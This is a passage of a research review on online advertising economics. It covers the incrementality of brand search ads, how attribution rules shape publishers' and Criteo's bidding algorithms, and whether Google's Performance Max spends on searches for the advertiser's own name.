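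The higher range comes from brands that had chosen not to advertise. Those brands may also differ in other ways that affect how many searchers they lose, such as having fewer loyal customers. *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* (Simonov and Hill, 2021) avoided this problem by studying brands that normally held the top slot but lost it by chance.

Bing runs a randomized auction on a small fraction of its searches for its own purposes, such as learning how often people click each ad. According to a draft of *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search* (Simonov and Hill, 2018), Bing removes the minimum score an ad needs to appear, randomly picks how many ads can go above the free results, shuffles the ads and fills the slots in the new order. A brand that bid enough for the top slot can end up below a rival or off the page.

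The draft covers 586,762 of these searches for 1,291 brands. Bing had not designed the shuffle as a balanced experiment, and pages with four ads tended to come from searches that many companies had bid on. Simonov and Hill therefore estimated which ads would have appeared without the shuffle and compared searches with the same estimated set of ads. For each of the lower slots, they were right about whether a rival would have appeared about 95% of the time.

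In the published results, rivals took 6–15% of a brand's traffic when the brand lost the top slot and 1–2% when it kept the slot. The earlier comparison between brands therefore overstated the threat, probably by a factor of two or more. But the shuffle often put a weak rival in the top slot, which the strongest rival would normally take if it were empty. In the draft, when the strongest rival held that slot, a brand facing one rival lost about 10 percentage points of its traffic, and a brand facing four lost about 25.

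In the published study, about 20–47% of people who clicked on a rival returned to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with 7% of those who clicked the brand's own link. Simonov and Hill had no data on purchases, so they used these quick returns as a sign that a visit had failed. In one day of data described in the draft, 87% of quick returns from a rival led to another search for the brand. The draft's quick-return rate for rivals was about 43%, so roughly 37 of every 100 clicks on a rival led to another search for the brand.

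The people who left were also less committed to the brand in the first place. With no ads on the page, 86.6% of searchers clicked through to the brand, and 6.18% of those clicks ended in a quick return. With four rivals on the page and no brand ad, 65.9% clicked through, and the quick-return rate fell to 3.48%. The 20.7 percentage points that went missing must therefore have had a quick-return rate, when they still went to the brand, of

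(86.6 × 6.18% − 65.9 × 3.48%)/20.7 = 14.8%.

These people came back about 43% of the time after clicking on rivals. Some may have clicked by mistake, while others may have wanted a brief look at the alternative. Most of the quick returns came after 3 to 12 seconds. Simonov and Hill think this timing fits deliberate browsing better, but they could not rule out confusion.

Evidence from outside Bing is mixed. *Search Engine Revenue from Navigational and Brand Advertising* (Gleason, Koeninger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Golden and Horton in which winning auctions on a competitor's name brought the winner no extra clicks. It also describes a test at the car site Edmunds.com, a much smaller brand than eBay, where free links replaced less than half of the paid traffic. The measurement company Haus reports in *When Is Branded Search Worth the Investment?* (2025) that brand ads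 cause more extra sales when several competitors bid on the brand's name, and that they influence new customers more than existing ones, as eBay's non-brand ads did.

Bing's advertising team published a much larger estimate in 2014. According to Search Engine Watch's *Brand Terms*, the three leading tax advertisers got 88 clicks per 100 searches for their names with an ad in the top slot and 56 without one. The article describes no randomization, so the two sets of searches may have differed in other ways. Competition probably explains part of the 32-click gain, since tax companies often bid on each other's names. ClickZ's *Your Brand* reports that brand ads in this study cut rivals' share of clicks from 24% to 7%. But in Simonov and Hill's draft, brands lost only 25 clicks per 100 searches even when four rivals advertised, with the strongest one on top.

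### When a brand click is worth buying

An extra visit costs the listed price of a click times the number of paid clicks, divided by the number of extra visits. The table applies this formula to 1,000 searches for a brand. The top row uses figures from Rao and Simonov, and the other rows use figures from Simonov and Hill's draft, with the strongest rival taking the top slot if the brand leaves it. The price is $0.23 a click, the median for brands in the draft.

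| Rivals advertising | Paid clicks | Extra visits | Paid clicks per extra visit | Cost per extra visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 14 | 28.6 | $6.57 |
| One | 454 | 101 | 4.5 | $1.03 |
| Two | 530 | 158 | 3.4 | $0.77 |
| Three | 600 | 228 | 2.6 | $0.60 |

A brand's paid clicks increase with competition partly because rivals' ads push its free link down the page. More of its visitors then arrive through its ad, which the brand has to pay for. In the draft, 38% of a brand's traffic came through its ad when no rival advertised and 70.5% when three did. Rivals can therefore make a brand's advertising more expensive even if they take few of its customers.

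Suppose 5% of visits lead to a sale and each sale earns the brand $24, so a visit is worth $1.20. With three rivals, the ads cost $138 and bring in extra visits worth $274, while without rivals they cost $92 and bring in extra visits worth $17. An auto-bidder that receives only attributed conversions would count 30 sales in the first case and 20 in the second, both at $4.60 per sale. The ads caused about 11 of the 30 sales and fewer than one of the 20.

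A brand with no rivals would probably pay less than $0.23 a click, because competing bids help set the price. At $0.06 a click, the ads would still lose money, but the cost per attributed conversion would fall to $1.20, so the bidder would score these wasted clicks as nearly four times better value than the useful ones.

The table also somewhat overstates the value of defence, because some visitors who click on a rival come back. If 37% of them do, an extra visit costs about $0.96 with three rivals and $1.64 with one. If a visit is worth $1.20, the brand should then defend its name against three rivals but not against one. To distinguish these cases, a bidder would need to know the brand's p0, the chance that each searcher buys without the ad, and p0 depends on which other ads are on the page.

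The effect of stopping brand ads also depends on how rivals react. Rao and Simonov found that competitors were on average 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise on a brand's name when the brand did not. For 31% of brands the increase was more than 10 points, and for 8.4% it was more than 50 points. Rivals started advertising right after the brand stopped, which suggests they were using software that responds to other bidders. A company that checks for competing ads while running its own may therefore underestimate how many would appear if it stopped.

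### The prisoner's dilemma

Two companies could face the prisoner's dilemma that Blake and colleagues described. Suppose 1,000 people search for each company by name, and a visit is worth $2 to a company if the person searched for that company and $1 if they searched for its rival. These values are invented, but the rest of the example uses figures from Simonov and Hill's draft.

If neither company advertises on either name, both get their usual visitors for free. If one starts bidding on the other's name, the target could lose about 101 visits, worth $202. It can prevent nearly all of that loss by advertising on its own name, which costs $104 for 454 clicks. The attacker still gets about 13 clicks at $0.92 each, the median price for a rival in the second slot, and makes a $1 profit. Bidding on the other's name is profitable whatever the other company does, so both companies attack and defend.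 Each then spends about $104 to protect visitors it used to get for free and makes $1 from the attack, while the search engine collects more than $200.

The dilemma disappears if the attack loses money, which in this example would happen if a stolen visit were worth less than $0.92. That is plausible when so many people leave within seconds. A company whose auto-bidder maximizes attributed conversions might attack anyway, because the bidder compares the price of a click with the credit it earns and doesn't account for how the other company will respond.

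Gleason and colleagues recorded the browsing of 926 US residents in late 2020 and estimated that ads on searches for particular companies or sites brought in 28–36% of Google's search revenue. That share includes ads from those companies and from other advertisers. Google's search ads brought in $149 billion in 2021, and 28–36% of that would be about $42 billion to $54 billion.

### What firms did after the eBay news

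The *Harvard Business Review* covered eBay's result on March 11, 2013, and the BBC, *The Economist* and trade blogs followed. Rao and Simonov used Bing's records of 1,148 companies to see how advertisers reacted. The news was most relevant to companies that, like eBay, rarely faced a rival's ad, so the researchers compared 395 companies that had a rival's ad in the second slot less than 20% of the time with 145 that had one there more than 80% of the time.

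After the news, companies with few rivals advertised on searches for their own names 6.8 percentage points less often than they would have if they had followed the other group's trend. They had been advertising on about 63% of those searches, so this was a relative drop of 11%. Almost all of the drop came from companies that stopped these ads altogether.

The fall is relative to a rising trend. Brand advertising had been growing in both groups. After the news, it kept growing among companies with many rivals but leveled off among those with few. On average, companies with few rivals still advertised about 2.5 points more often after the news than before it. The estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have stayed on parallel paths, as they roughly had until then.

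Companies were, sensibly, less likely to drop their ads if rivals tended to take their place when they stopped. But well-known brands, which have the least to gain from these ads, reacted no more strongly than other brands.

Companies could also have copied eBay's experiment, since pausing an ad takes no programming. Rao and Simonov looked for weeks in which a company's brand advertising rose or fell by at least 50 percentage points. They found such changes in about 2% of weeks and detected no increase after the news.

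Many companies already had data they could have used. Of the 395 with few rivals, 72% had at least one such jump between October 2011 and May 2015. Rao and Simonov compared the weeks on either side of each jump to estimate the effect of brand ads for 282 companies. The average estimate was an increase of 2.9 percentage points in the chance of a click, somewhat more than the 1.4 to 2 points found in randomized experiments. They found no relationship between the size of a company's effect and how much it advertised in the last months of the data. Companies with a precise estimate close to zero were as likely to keep advertising as those with a clearly positive one.

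### Why so few changed course

Rao and Simonov suggest that marketing managers had little to gain from finding out whether the ads worked. An experiment that saves the company money can also reveal that a manager wasted it for years, and may lead to a smaller budget or lost jobs. Economists call this a principal-agent problem because the manager making the decision has different interests from the company.

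Brand ads can also make the rest of a manager's work look better. Rao and Simonov give an example in which people click brand ads on 45% of searches at $0.06 a click, and other ads on 6% of searches at $0.80. If a tenth of the searches are for the brand, combining the two lowers the average price of a click from $0.80 to $0.46. But if all the non-brand clicks are incremental and the brand ads add 14 visits per 1,000 brand searches, including the brand ads raises the cost of an extra visit from $0.80 to $0.83. The manager can report a 42% drop in the average price of a click even though the advertising has become slightly less efficient.

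How companies organize their marketing departments may add to the problem. Simonov and Hill mention anecdotal evidence that many companies have separate teams or agencies for paid and free search traffic. A team responsible only for paid traffic loses credit when a visitor switches to a free link, even though the company saves money.

This explanation fits Rao and Simonov's finding that public news had some effect and private evidence almost none. A finance chief can read about eBay in a magazine and order the brand ads to stop, but usually depends on the marketing team to run an experiment or analyze old data.

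Inattention could produce much the same pattern, and Rao and Simonov don't claim to rule it out. Many of the jumps in advertising were probably not deliberate tests. A campaign may have run out of money or changed hands, and perhaps nobody checked what happened to traffic. Most companies had only one or two jumps, so many of the estimates were too noisy to rely on.

The savings may also have been too small to notice. The median company in the data had about 576,000 searches for its name on Bing over more than three and a half years. If it had advertised on all of them, at a click rate of 45% and a price of $0.06 per click, it would have spent about $4,300 a year. Its spending on Google was probably much higher, but many companies may still have had no good reason to have an analyst study the question, whereas eBay had far more money at stake.

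Rao and Simonov had no data on who controlled each company's advertising or how those people were paid, so they could not separate bad incentives from inattention and low stakes as explanations for how companies responded. If incentives are the main cause, companies whose finance departments controlled the ad budget should have reacted more strongly than those that left it to marketing. Some companies do test their brand search ads. ContentGrip's *Is branded search worth it?* reports that the audio company Bose paused its ads to find out what they were adding.

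## How credit rules shape what publishers' bidding algorithms buy

The publisher of a news site or app often knows much more about each visitor than a banner advertiser does, and its software helps decide which ad the visitor sees. If an advertiser raises its bids for publishers that earn a lot of credit for sales, a publisher can profit by showing the ad to people who are about to buy.

Economists have worked out how profit-seeking publishers would respond to different credit rules, and one of them has estimated the effects using data from a live campaign. None of these studies recorded a publisher changing its behavior after an advertiser changed its rule. The closest evidence of a learned response comes from the ad company Criteo, where a bidding model's bids changed when researchers changed the credit rule in its training data.

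### Free-riding and baseline exploitation

Berman (2013), in *Beyond the Last Touch*, modeled two publishers that show one advertiser's ads to the same people. A share s of these people, the baseline, would buy without any ads. If the publishers show q1 and q2 ads, the share who buy is

x = s + (1 − s)·(q1 + q2)^ρ.

Ads reinforce one another when ρ is above 1, while each extra ad adds less than the one before when ρ is below 1. Showing q ads costs a publisher q²/2, so each extra ad costs more than the last. Berman assumes that publishers know s and maximize profit, so they don't learn anything in this model.

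Suppose there is no baseline and ρ is 1. Every 1,000 ads bring in one sale, worth $100 to the advertiser, and q thousand ads cost a publisher q²/2 dollars. A single company that owned the shop and both sites would show 100,000 ads on each site and make 200 sales, because another thousand ads on either site would cost more than the $100 they bring in. The table shows the results when the shop and the two sites are separate companies and the advertiser chooses its most profitable price under each payment rule.

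| How the advertiser pays | Ads on each site | Sales | Advertiser's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per ad | 50,000 | 100 | $5,000 |
| Per sale, split equally | 25,000 | 50 | $2,500 |
| Per sale, to the last publisher to show an ad | 86,000 | 172 | $8,600 |
| Per sale, by Shapley value | 50,000 | 100 | $5,000 |

The equal split does worst because publishers free-ride on each other's ads. The advertiser pays $50 per sale, and each publisher gets $25 no matter whose ad produced the sale. Each publisher pays the full cost of its own ads and collects half the commission on its rival's sales, so it stops at 25,000 ads.

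Under last-touch attribution, publishers compete for the commission. Berman multiplies each publisher's number of ads by a random number between 1 and d (d = 10 in the table), and the publisher with the larger result gets the credit. An extra ad now brings in sales and also takes credit from the rival, which largely eliminates the free-riding. But if d is 5 or less in this example, publishers can predict the winner so well that they compete too fiercely for the model to have a stable outcome.

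The Shapley value, a method from game theory, credits each publisher with its average contribution over every order in which the publishers could join the campaign. It does no better here than paying per ad.

Last-touch attribution looks good in the table only because the example assumes nobody would have bought without the ads. Suppose there are also 100 people who would buy anyway, and both publishers can recognize them. Under the equal split, publishers collect their commission on these sales regardless, so they show these people no ads. Under last-touch attribution, they have to show ads to get paid. At the same $50 commission, each publisher shows the 100 buyers about 55,000 ads, spends about $1,500 and collects $2,500. The advertiser pays $5,000 and gains no extra sales. Berman calls this exploiting the baseline.

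Berman's remedy is to measure the baseline with a holdout test and then use the Shapley value to pay only for sales above it. If every value of s from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the experiment is worth running in the model with any population larger than six people. The threshold is so low because the advertiser in the model already knows how well ads work on everyone outside the baseline. Real advertisers need far larger tests because they don't know this.

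Berman also looked for baseline exploitation in a British car-rental campaign from April and May 2013. Eight publishers showed 40.4 million ads to 13.4 million people. Last-touch attribution credited one retargeting publisher with 3,769 of the 6,030 conversions. Among people who had visited the rental site without buying, those who then saw ads from two or more publishers were about as likely to convert as those who saw none. A modified Shapley calculation moved more than 1,000 of the conversions to the baseline.

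This fits the idea of publishers chasing likely buyers, but the data come from ordinary campaign records, not an experiment. In a regression on the same data, no publisher had a significant positive effect and four had significant negative ones. Ads seldom put people off renting a car, so the negative results probably reflect some other difference between people who saw the ads and people who didn't, which could distort the other estimates too. Retargeting also reaches likely buyers by design, so the large share of credit one publisher earned from it isn't evidence that its software had learned to seek credit.

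The paper's focus later changed. Berman (2018), a manuscript still titled *Beyond the Last Touch*, gives publishers no private information about buyers and studies how advertisers should bid when nobody knows which people will visit both sites. In that setting, last-touch attribution leads an advertiser to buy too many ads, and either the Shapley value or no attribution always earns at least as much as last-touch does. The version that *Marketing Science* published that year under the same title has this newer focus, so the argument about exploiting the baseline rests on the 2013 draft.

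### Reporting a click late

*Beyond Last-Click* (An, Qi and colleagues, 2025) showed that last-click attribution also gives platforms a reason to misreport click times. Advertisers used to route clicks through an independent measurement company that recorded the time of each one. Many now rely on the platforms to report those times.

Suppose someone clicks platform A's ad at 10:40 and platform B's ad at 10:50, then buys at 11:00. B should get the credit. If A waits 15 minutes before reporting its click, the click appears to have happened at 10:55 and A wins. If A waits 25 minutes, its report arrives after the purchase and A gets no credit.

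Each platform in the model must pick one delay for all its clicks, without knowing when people will buy. If two identical platforms use the same delay, and each report has probability F of arriving before the purchase, each platform wins half of the cases in which at least one report arrives in time, or (1 − (1 − F)²)/2. A platform that switched to honest reporting would win at least whenever its rival's report arrived after the purchase, which has probability 1 − F. The platforms will keep the delay only if it wins them at least as much credit as honest reporting would, which requires F to be at least 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The true last click gets the credit only when both reports arrive in time, so in the worst case this happens for 0.586², or 34%, of sales.

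If the two platforms differ, accuracy under last-click attribution can fall almost to zero. Accuracy here is how often the credit goes to the platform with the true last click, whether or not its ad caused the sale. An and colleagues propose a rule that bases a platform's credit on what the other platforms report, so a platform can't gain by delaying its own report. In the worst case, this rule is 75% accurate for two identical platforms and about 70% accurate for two different ones.

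An and colleagues assume that platforms act strategically and argue that an advertiser could hardly detect it. Their result is about incentives and is not evidence that any platform delays its reports.

### How credit becomes pay

On ad exchanges, advertisers usually pay for each ad shown, not for each sale. *Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) explains why a credit rule can still matter to publishers when an auto-bidder uses past credit to set future bids.

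In Huang's simplest example, a publisher has two equally large groups of visitors. People in group A always convert, with or without the ad. People in group B convert half the time with the ad and never without it. The publisher can tell the groups apart, but the advertiser can't. The auto-bidder targets $4 per conversion, so it bids $4 times the attributed conversion rate from the previous period.

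| Who sees the ad | Attributed conversion rate | Next bid | Share of attributed conversions the ad caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 100% | $4 | 0% |
| Both groups | 75% | $3 | 33% |
| Group B only | 50% | $2 | 100% |

The publisher gets the highest bid by showing the ad only to people on whom it has no effect.

Huang proves more generally that this link between credit and bids gives publishers the same incentives as a contract based partly on credited conversions. The simplest case has one publisher, which values future income as much as present income. Suppose n people see the ad in each period and a share r of them bring the publisher credit, so the bid is T·r, where T is the target. Now the publisher considers one more person. Let y be 1 if that person will bring credit and 0 otherwise. Showing the ad earns the current bid, T·r. It also changes the credited share by about (y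 − r)/n, and therefore the next bid by T·(y − r)/n. Over the n ads in the next period, that change is worth T·(y − r). The total is

T·r + T·(y − r) = T·y.

The publisher gains T from each person who brings it credit and nothing from anyone else, as if the advertiser paid a commission on each credited conversion. When there are several publishers, y becomes the fraction of the credit that the rule assigns to this publisher.

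Some rules try to credit each publisher with its causal effect. In Huang's version, the publisher's gain from a conversion shrinks by the average rate at which people with the same history of other ads convert without this publisher's ad. This weakens the incentive to target people who would have bought anyway but doesn't remove it, because the deduction is an average. If the deduction is 20%, a publisher that spots someone certain to buy still gains 80% of a full payment by showing that person a useless ad.

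Huang assumes that publishers understand how the bids respond to credit, but points out that this behavior could also arise without anyone intending it. Publishers already run software that adjusts incoming bids to maximize long-run revenue, and that software could learn to act in ways that earn credit. The paper raises this as a possibility and does not document a case.

### Huang's experiment

For seven days in 2023, Huang bid through an ad exchange for space on two major publishers, on behalf of an anonymous online service provider. Huang rescaled the money so that a conversion was worth 10,000. On that scale, each bid had a one-half chance of being 28 and was otherwise drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 28. The top bid was roughly the advertiser's break-even price, and it won about 99.7% of the time.

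After each win, the exchange reported the lowest bid that would have won. Huang treats this figure as the publisher's opportunity cost, or what the publisher gives up by not using the slot for something else. Huang bid only on each person's first visit to each publisher to keep the ad histories simple.

The data cover 117,905 people who visited both publishers. Purchases were too rare to analyze, so a conversion here means a visit to the advertiser's website.

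| Ads seen | Conversion rate, publisher 1 visited first | Conversion rate, publisher 2 visited first |
|---|---|---|
| Both publishers | 0.589% | 0.601% |
| Publisher 1 only | 0.209% | 0.316% |
| Publisher 2 only | 0.192% | 0.269% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

None of the 5,740 people who saw no ad visited the advertiser's site. With a sample that size, the true baseline, meaning the visit rate without ads, could still be as high as about 0.05%, but even that is less than a tenth of the rate among people who saw both ads. The comparison isn't perfectly random, because expensive slots were harder to win at any given bid. Still, this advertiser seems to have had almost no baseline for a publisher to exploit, whereas eBay had a very large one.

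In Huang's experiment, bids didn't respond to conversions, so no credit rule was in force and publishers had no new reason to change whom they showed the ad to. Huang deliberately kept bids unresponsive to measure costs and conversion rates without interference from strategic behavior. The experiment therefore can't show how a publisher's algorithm reacts to credit. Huang also found little evidence that publishers' costs were related to who would convert. Only one of four estimates of that relationship was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level.

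### The simulated returns

Huang used the experiment's estimates to simulate how the two publishers would behave under different rules. In the simulation, a publisher shows the ad when the pay it expects covers its opportunity cost, and the advertiser sets the most profitable payments it can within a fixed budget.

The rules differ most when a person sees the ad on both publishers. Those who visited publisher 1 first and saw both ads had 5.89 conversions per 1,000 people. The credit columns below show the result of applying each rule to the experiment's conversion rates, and the last column comes from the simulation.

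| Credit rule | Credit to publisher 1 | Credit to publisher 2 | Simulated return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First touch | 5.89 | 0 | 122.6% |
| Last touch | 0 | 5.89 | 121.1% |
| Equal split | 2.95 | 2.95 | 110.3% |
| Shapley value | 3.03 | 2.86 | 110.2% |
| Causal effect | 3.97 | 3.80 | 109.5% |
| Sole publisher | 0 | 0 | 146.6% |

The last row is Huang's proposal, under which the advertiser pays a publisher only when a person converts after seeing the ad on that publisher alone. If both publishers showed the ad, neither is paid, even though people who saw it on both were the most likely to convert.

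The rule works in the simulation because the two publishers' costs tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.24. A person who is cheap to reach on one site is often cheap to reach on the other, so both publishers are likely to show them the ad. The advertiser saves money on these people and can offer more for conversions that follow an ad on one site alone. With the higher offer, publishers show the ad to people who are expensive to reach. If the costs moved in opposite directions, the advertiser should, according to a version of Huang's theory, do nearly the reverse and pay publishers only when all of them had shown the ad.

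Huang reports that the sole-publisher rule gives a relative increase in return on investment of 20–40%. In simulation, the rule returned 146.6%, which is 20% higher than the return under first-touch attribution and 39% higher than the 105.2% under a plain payment per conversion. The value of conversions per dollar spent rose less, by 11–20%, to $2.47 from between $2.05 and $2.23 under the other two.

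The estimated model includes no people who would have converted anyway, so none of that gain comes from avoiding them. The sole-publisher rule also wouldn't stop a publisher from profiting from such people. In the example with groups A and B, a publisher that showed the ad only to group A would collect the full payment for every conversion.

Crediting causal effects did worse than last-touch attribution in the simulation. Because the two ads reinforced each other, the causal rule credited 7.77 conversions when only 5.89 took place. Huang's explanation for the worse result is that the causal rule, like the other rules that share credit, rewards both publishers for the same person. The best rule in the simulation rewards neither, and first-touch and last-touch attribution come closer to it by rewarding only one.

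In the September 2024 paper, Huang describes a planned test of the sole-publisher rule. Another advertiser would randomly divide six groups of users into two sets of three, and one set would switch to the new rule in the third week of the eight-week test. There are only 20 ways to choose three groups out of six, so even the most favorable split would come up by luck one time in 20. The paper has no results from this test, so the 20–40% figure is a prediction.

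### Criteo's bidders

Criteo buys ad space for advertisers, which pay for the clicks or conversions credited to its ads. Under a last-click rule with a 30-day window, one click gives Criteo a claim to any purchase within that window, unless a rival gets a later click. A second click soon after the first adds almost nothing to that claim.

*Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising* (Diemert, Meynet and colleagues, 2017) compared several bidders on 30 days of Criteo's records. Two were prediction models that used the same information about each person and ad. One learned from data that marked the last click before a sale as the success, and the other from data that marked the first. The last-click model bid far above its normal level just after a click, then gradually lowered its bids. The first-click model bid below its normal level after a click and raised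 its bids later.

Only the credit rule in the training data differed, so it must have caused the difference in bids. This is the clearest case in these studies of a model learning to bid for credit, though it happened in a replay of past auctions, not live ones. The last-click model also wasn't very good at winning credit, because it bid most for people who had just clicked, and Criteo was already likely to get credit for their purchases.

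Diemert and colleagues designed a bidder to avoid this. They estimated that if someone buys at a time δ after clicking a Criteo ad, the chance that Criteo gets the credit is e^(−λδ). If a new click comes a time t after the previous one, it raises that chance from e^(−λ(δ+t)) to e^(−λδ), where δ now runs from the new click. As a share of the new chance, the increase is

1 − e^(−λt).

The new bidder multiplies its usual bid by this fraction. The estimate of λ was 6.25 × 10⁻⁶. If time is measured in seconds, which seems likely, the bidder offers about 2% of its usual bid an hour after a click, 42% after a day and 98% after a week.

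The offline comparison couldn't show which bidder was better, because each scored higher under its own credit rule. The new bidder scored 12% higher than the last-click bidder under Criteo's attribution model and 14% lower under last-click attribution.

Criteo then tried a version of the new bidder in live auctions, randomly assigning users to it or to the existing system. Diemert and colleagues reported a 5.5% gain in a long-term measure based on the value to advertisers minus the cost. They also reported, without giving figures, that advertisers got more conversions for their money, users saw fewer repeated ads, and Criteo's short-term revenue fell. The test dates from 2017 or earlier, when second-price auctions were still standard. It had no holdout group, so it did not measure how many conversions either bidder caused.

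The new bidder still bought credit, but it was designed not to pay for the same credit twice. For someone who hadn't clicked before, it bid in proportion to the chance of a credited sale, without accounting for the chance that the person would have bought anyway.

### Splitting credit by repeated estimation

In *Robust label attribution for real-time bidding*, Criteo researchers Bompaire, Désir and Heymann (2021) give a hypothetical example of a bidder that learns to seek credit because it is trained on last-touch labels. There are two kinds of ad. Ad A persuades people to buy, while ad B has no effect but always appears just before a purchase. The bidder learns to overvalue B and undervalue A, so it buys too few of the ads that work. Sales fall, and eventually the bidder's own credit does too.

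Bompaire and colleagues propose valuing each ad by how much it adds to the expected reward from the ads a person has already seen. Their algorithm starts with a rough division of the credit and trains a model to predict each ad's value. It then redivides the credit for each sale in proportion to those predictions and retrains the model. It repeats these steps until the values reach a fixed point, where they stop changing.

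Suppose 300 people see only ad A, another 300 see A and then ad B, and 10% of each group buys. Last-touch attribution credits A with 30 sales from 600 views, a value of 5%, and B with 30 sales from 300 views, a value of 10%. The next round divides the second group's 30 sales in proportion to these values, so A gets 10 of them, for a total of 40, and B gets 20. Both ads are now worth 6.7%. After another round A is worth 7.5% and B 5%, and the values keep moving towards 10% for A and zero for B, which are correct if nobody buys without an ad.

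On a large public Criteo dataset, the method outperformed last-touch labels on several measures. But it always divides the whole reward among the ads, even for sales that would have happened anyway. If the 10% in the example would have bought without seeing any ad, the algorithm would still end up valuing A at 10%.

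## Google's automated campaigns and searches for the advertiser's own name

Performance Max, which Google launched in 2021, is a single automated campaign that buys ads across Google's services, including Search, YouTube, Gmail and Maps. Companies have often bought ads on searches for their own names through separate campaigns, where they can see what those ads cost. Performance Max can buy the same clicks, and many marketers suspect that it spends heavily on them because they bring in credited sales cheaply. The way Google's software sets bids makes this plausible. But there is little published evidence on how much money Performance Max wastes this way, and the most relevant experiments come from a company that sells such tests.

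### How Performance Max sets its bids

According to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*, the advertiser sets a budget, chooses which conversions count, and supplies text, images and videos. It can also assign values to conversions and set a target CPA or target ROAS. Google's software then picks the audience, the ad and the bid. The advertiser can suggest audiences and search topics, but the campaign can go beyond them.

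Smart Bidding sets the bids. It learns from the actions the advertiser includes in its "Conversions" column and uses results for individual search queries from across the account, as Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* explains. Sales from brand searches in one campaign could therefore raise bids for similar searches in another.

Smart Bidding also follows the advertiser's chosen attribution model, according to Google's *Smart Bidding*. The usual choice is data-driven attribution, which Google calibrates using "incrementality signals", according to *Set up Conversion Lift based on users*. This calibration may reduce the credit that brand clicks receive, but Google doesn't explain there what the signals are or how much difference they make. And if a buyer clicked only one ad, a model that divides each sale among the buyer's ads gives that ad all the credit.

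### How brand searches get in

Performance Max doesn't need a list of keywords. It finds searches by analyzing the advertiser's web pages, ads and product listings, according to Google's *What’s new in Performance Max campaigns* (2023). A default setting extends the ads to more searches with "a strong likelihood of leading to conversions" (Google, *Multiply conversions with Performance Max*). A search for the advertiser's own name fits that description well, and Performance Max can buy ads on it unless the advertiser opts out.

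If an advertiser also has an ordinary Search campaign for its name, Google prefers that campaign over Performance Max when one of its keywords exactly matches the search. If none does, the campaign with the higher Ad Rank, Google's score for ordering ads, gets the slot, according to Google's *How Performance Max interacts with other campaigns in your account*.

The Search campaign gets this priority only when it can run. If its budget runs out by mid-afternoon, Performance Max can show ads on that evening's brand searches. Google acknowledges that Performance Max may sometimes show ads for an advertiser's brand keywords even when the advertiser has set them to exact match.

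### What overlap between campaigns can show

The most widely available evidence comes from companies that can see many advertisers' accounts. In *Is Performance Max Cannibalizing Your Search Campaigns?*, Vallaeys, who runs the ad-management software company Optmyzr, examined 503 accounts in February 2025. In 91% of them, Performance Max had shown an ad on at least one search identical to a keyword in the advertiser's Search campaigns.

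Adalysis, which also sells ad software, published a figure that sounds very different. Its study, *Is Performance Max cannibalizing your Search ads?* (Brad, 2024), used about 1.2 million search terms from more than 3,300 campaigns outside retail. Performance Max ads appeared for existing Search keywords only 2.8% of the time, according to Search Engine Land.

The two findings are compatible, because Optmyzr counted an account if it had any overlap. If each search term had an independent 2.8% chance of overlapping, an account with 100 terms would have a 94% chance of at least one overlap. The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of an advertiser's traffic is affected.

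Neither figure is specific to brand searches, and neither study shows what would have happened without the Performance Max ad. The searcher might have clicked the company's ordinary search ad, its free link or a rival's ad. If the searcher would have clicked the ordinary search ad, Performance Max has mainly taken credit from another campaign, and the advertiser loses money only if the new click costs more or converts less often. Vallaeys had no cost data for Performance Max searches. Conversion rates differed by less than 10% for about three quarters of the overlapping keywords, and Search more often had the higher rate among the rest.

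These studies also don't track changes over time, so they can't show a bidder learning to favor brand searches. An advertiser's brand clicks could increase because its Search campaign ran out of money or because more people searched for its name.

### Tests with and without brand terms

Advertisers can test more directly whether the ads produce additional sales by running a geo experiment. The measurement company Haus describes a design with three groups of regions. One group gets no Performance Max ads, one gets the campaign with brand terms, and one gets the campaign without them.

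The kitchenware company Caraway ran this test for three weeks, with a third of US market areas in each group. Haus' *Caraway Maximizes PMax via 3-Cell Incrementality Test* reports that, contrary to the team's fears, the campaign with brand terms brought in 1.95 times as much extra revenue as the one without them, and 1.75 times as much from new customers.

Google's reports overstated the revenue from the campaign with brand terms by 33%. If that means they showed $1.33 for every dollar the ads added, about a quarter of the credited revenue would have come in anyway. Haus doesn't report what Caraway spent on each version, so the test doesn't show which gave the better return. The campaign without brand terms may also have bought fewer ads of other kinds, because it lacked the cheap conversions that leave room for more expensive ones under an average target.

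Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* (2024) pools results from several companies that ran the same kind of test. Excluding brand terms increased extra revenue in half of the experiments, and by 24% on average across all of them. In every experiment that tracked new customers, excluding brand terms lowered the cost of acquiring one, by 19% to 60%.

Haus doesn't give the number of experiments or any margins of error. Since each version won half the time, a few large results could account for the 24% average. The new-customer result is more consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with Caraway's. If Caraway was in that subset, and its new customers spent about the same in both groups, the version with brand terms must have cost more than 1.75 times as much to run.

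Companies whose average order was above $238 got 27% more incremental revenue when they kept brand terms. Haus suggests that such companies make too few sales for the software to learn well without the brand data. If so, leaving brand searches in could help the bidder find other buyers, even if the brand ads themselves add little. But Haus didn't test this explanation, and companies with expensive products differ in other ways too.

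Haus has also analyzed tests of ordinary Google campaigns that bid only on brand names. For brands facing heavy competition, the ads caused 37% of the sales Google credited to them, compared with 9% for brands facing little. At 9%, a campaign would need a reported ROAS of about 1,100% to bring in a dollar of extra sales per dollar spent. Google does report returns that high for some brand campaigns, so a low share of extra sales doesn't always mean a loss.

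Haus found a "significant" effect for 82% of brands in the first group and 35% in the second, but it called any effect significant if it had more than an 80% probability of being above zero. An ad that did nothing would meet that standard about one time in five. Among brands that also sold on Amazon, brand ads raised sales in the brand's own online shop by 3.1% on average and reduced its Amazon sales by 1.9%, so some of the extra sales had only moved from one shop to the other.

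Newton Baby, which sells baby products, told AdExchanger that it lost no sales when it dropped its brand search ads on Google after a Haus test, and that it saved 20 times what it paid Haus. Haus has a commercial interest in all of these results, and a story like this is good publicity for it, but it also published the Caraway result, which went against the usual complaint.

No independent experiment appears to have compared Performance Max with and without brand terms. *Advertising Incrementality Measurement Using Controlled Geo-Experiments* (2020) describes the closest test, which used an older automated Google campaign for promoting apps. The researchers suspended spending in one market and used a similar market to predict what conversions would otherwise have been. Conversions fell by 6.57%, a statistically significant drop. So an automated Google campaign can cause conversions, but the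 test didn't separate ads on brand searches from other ads.

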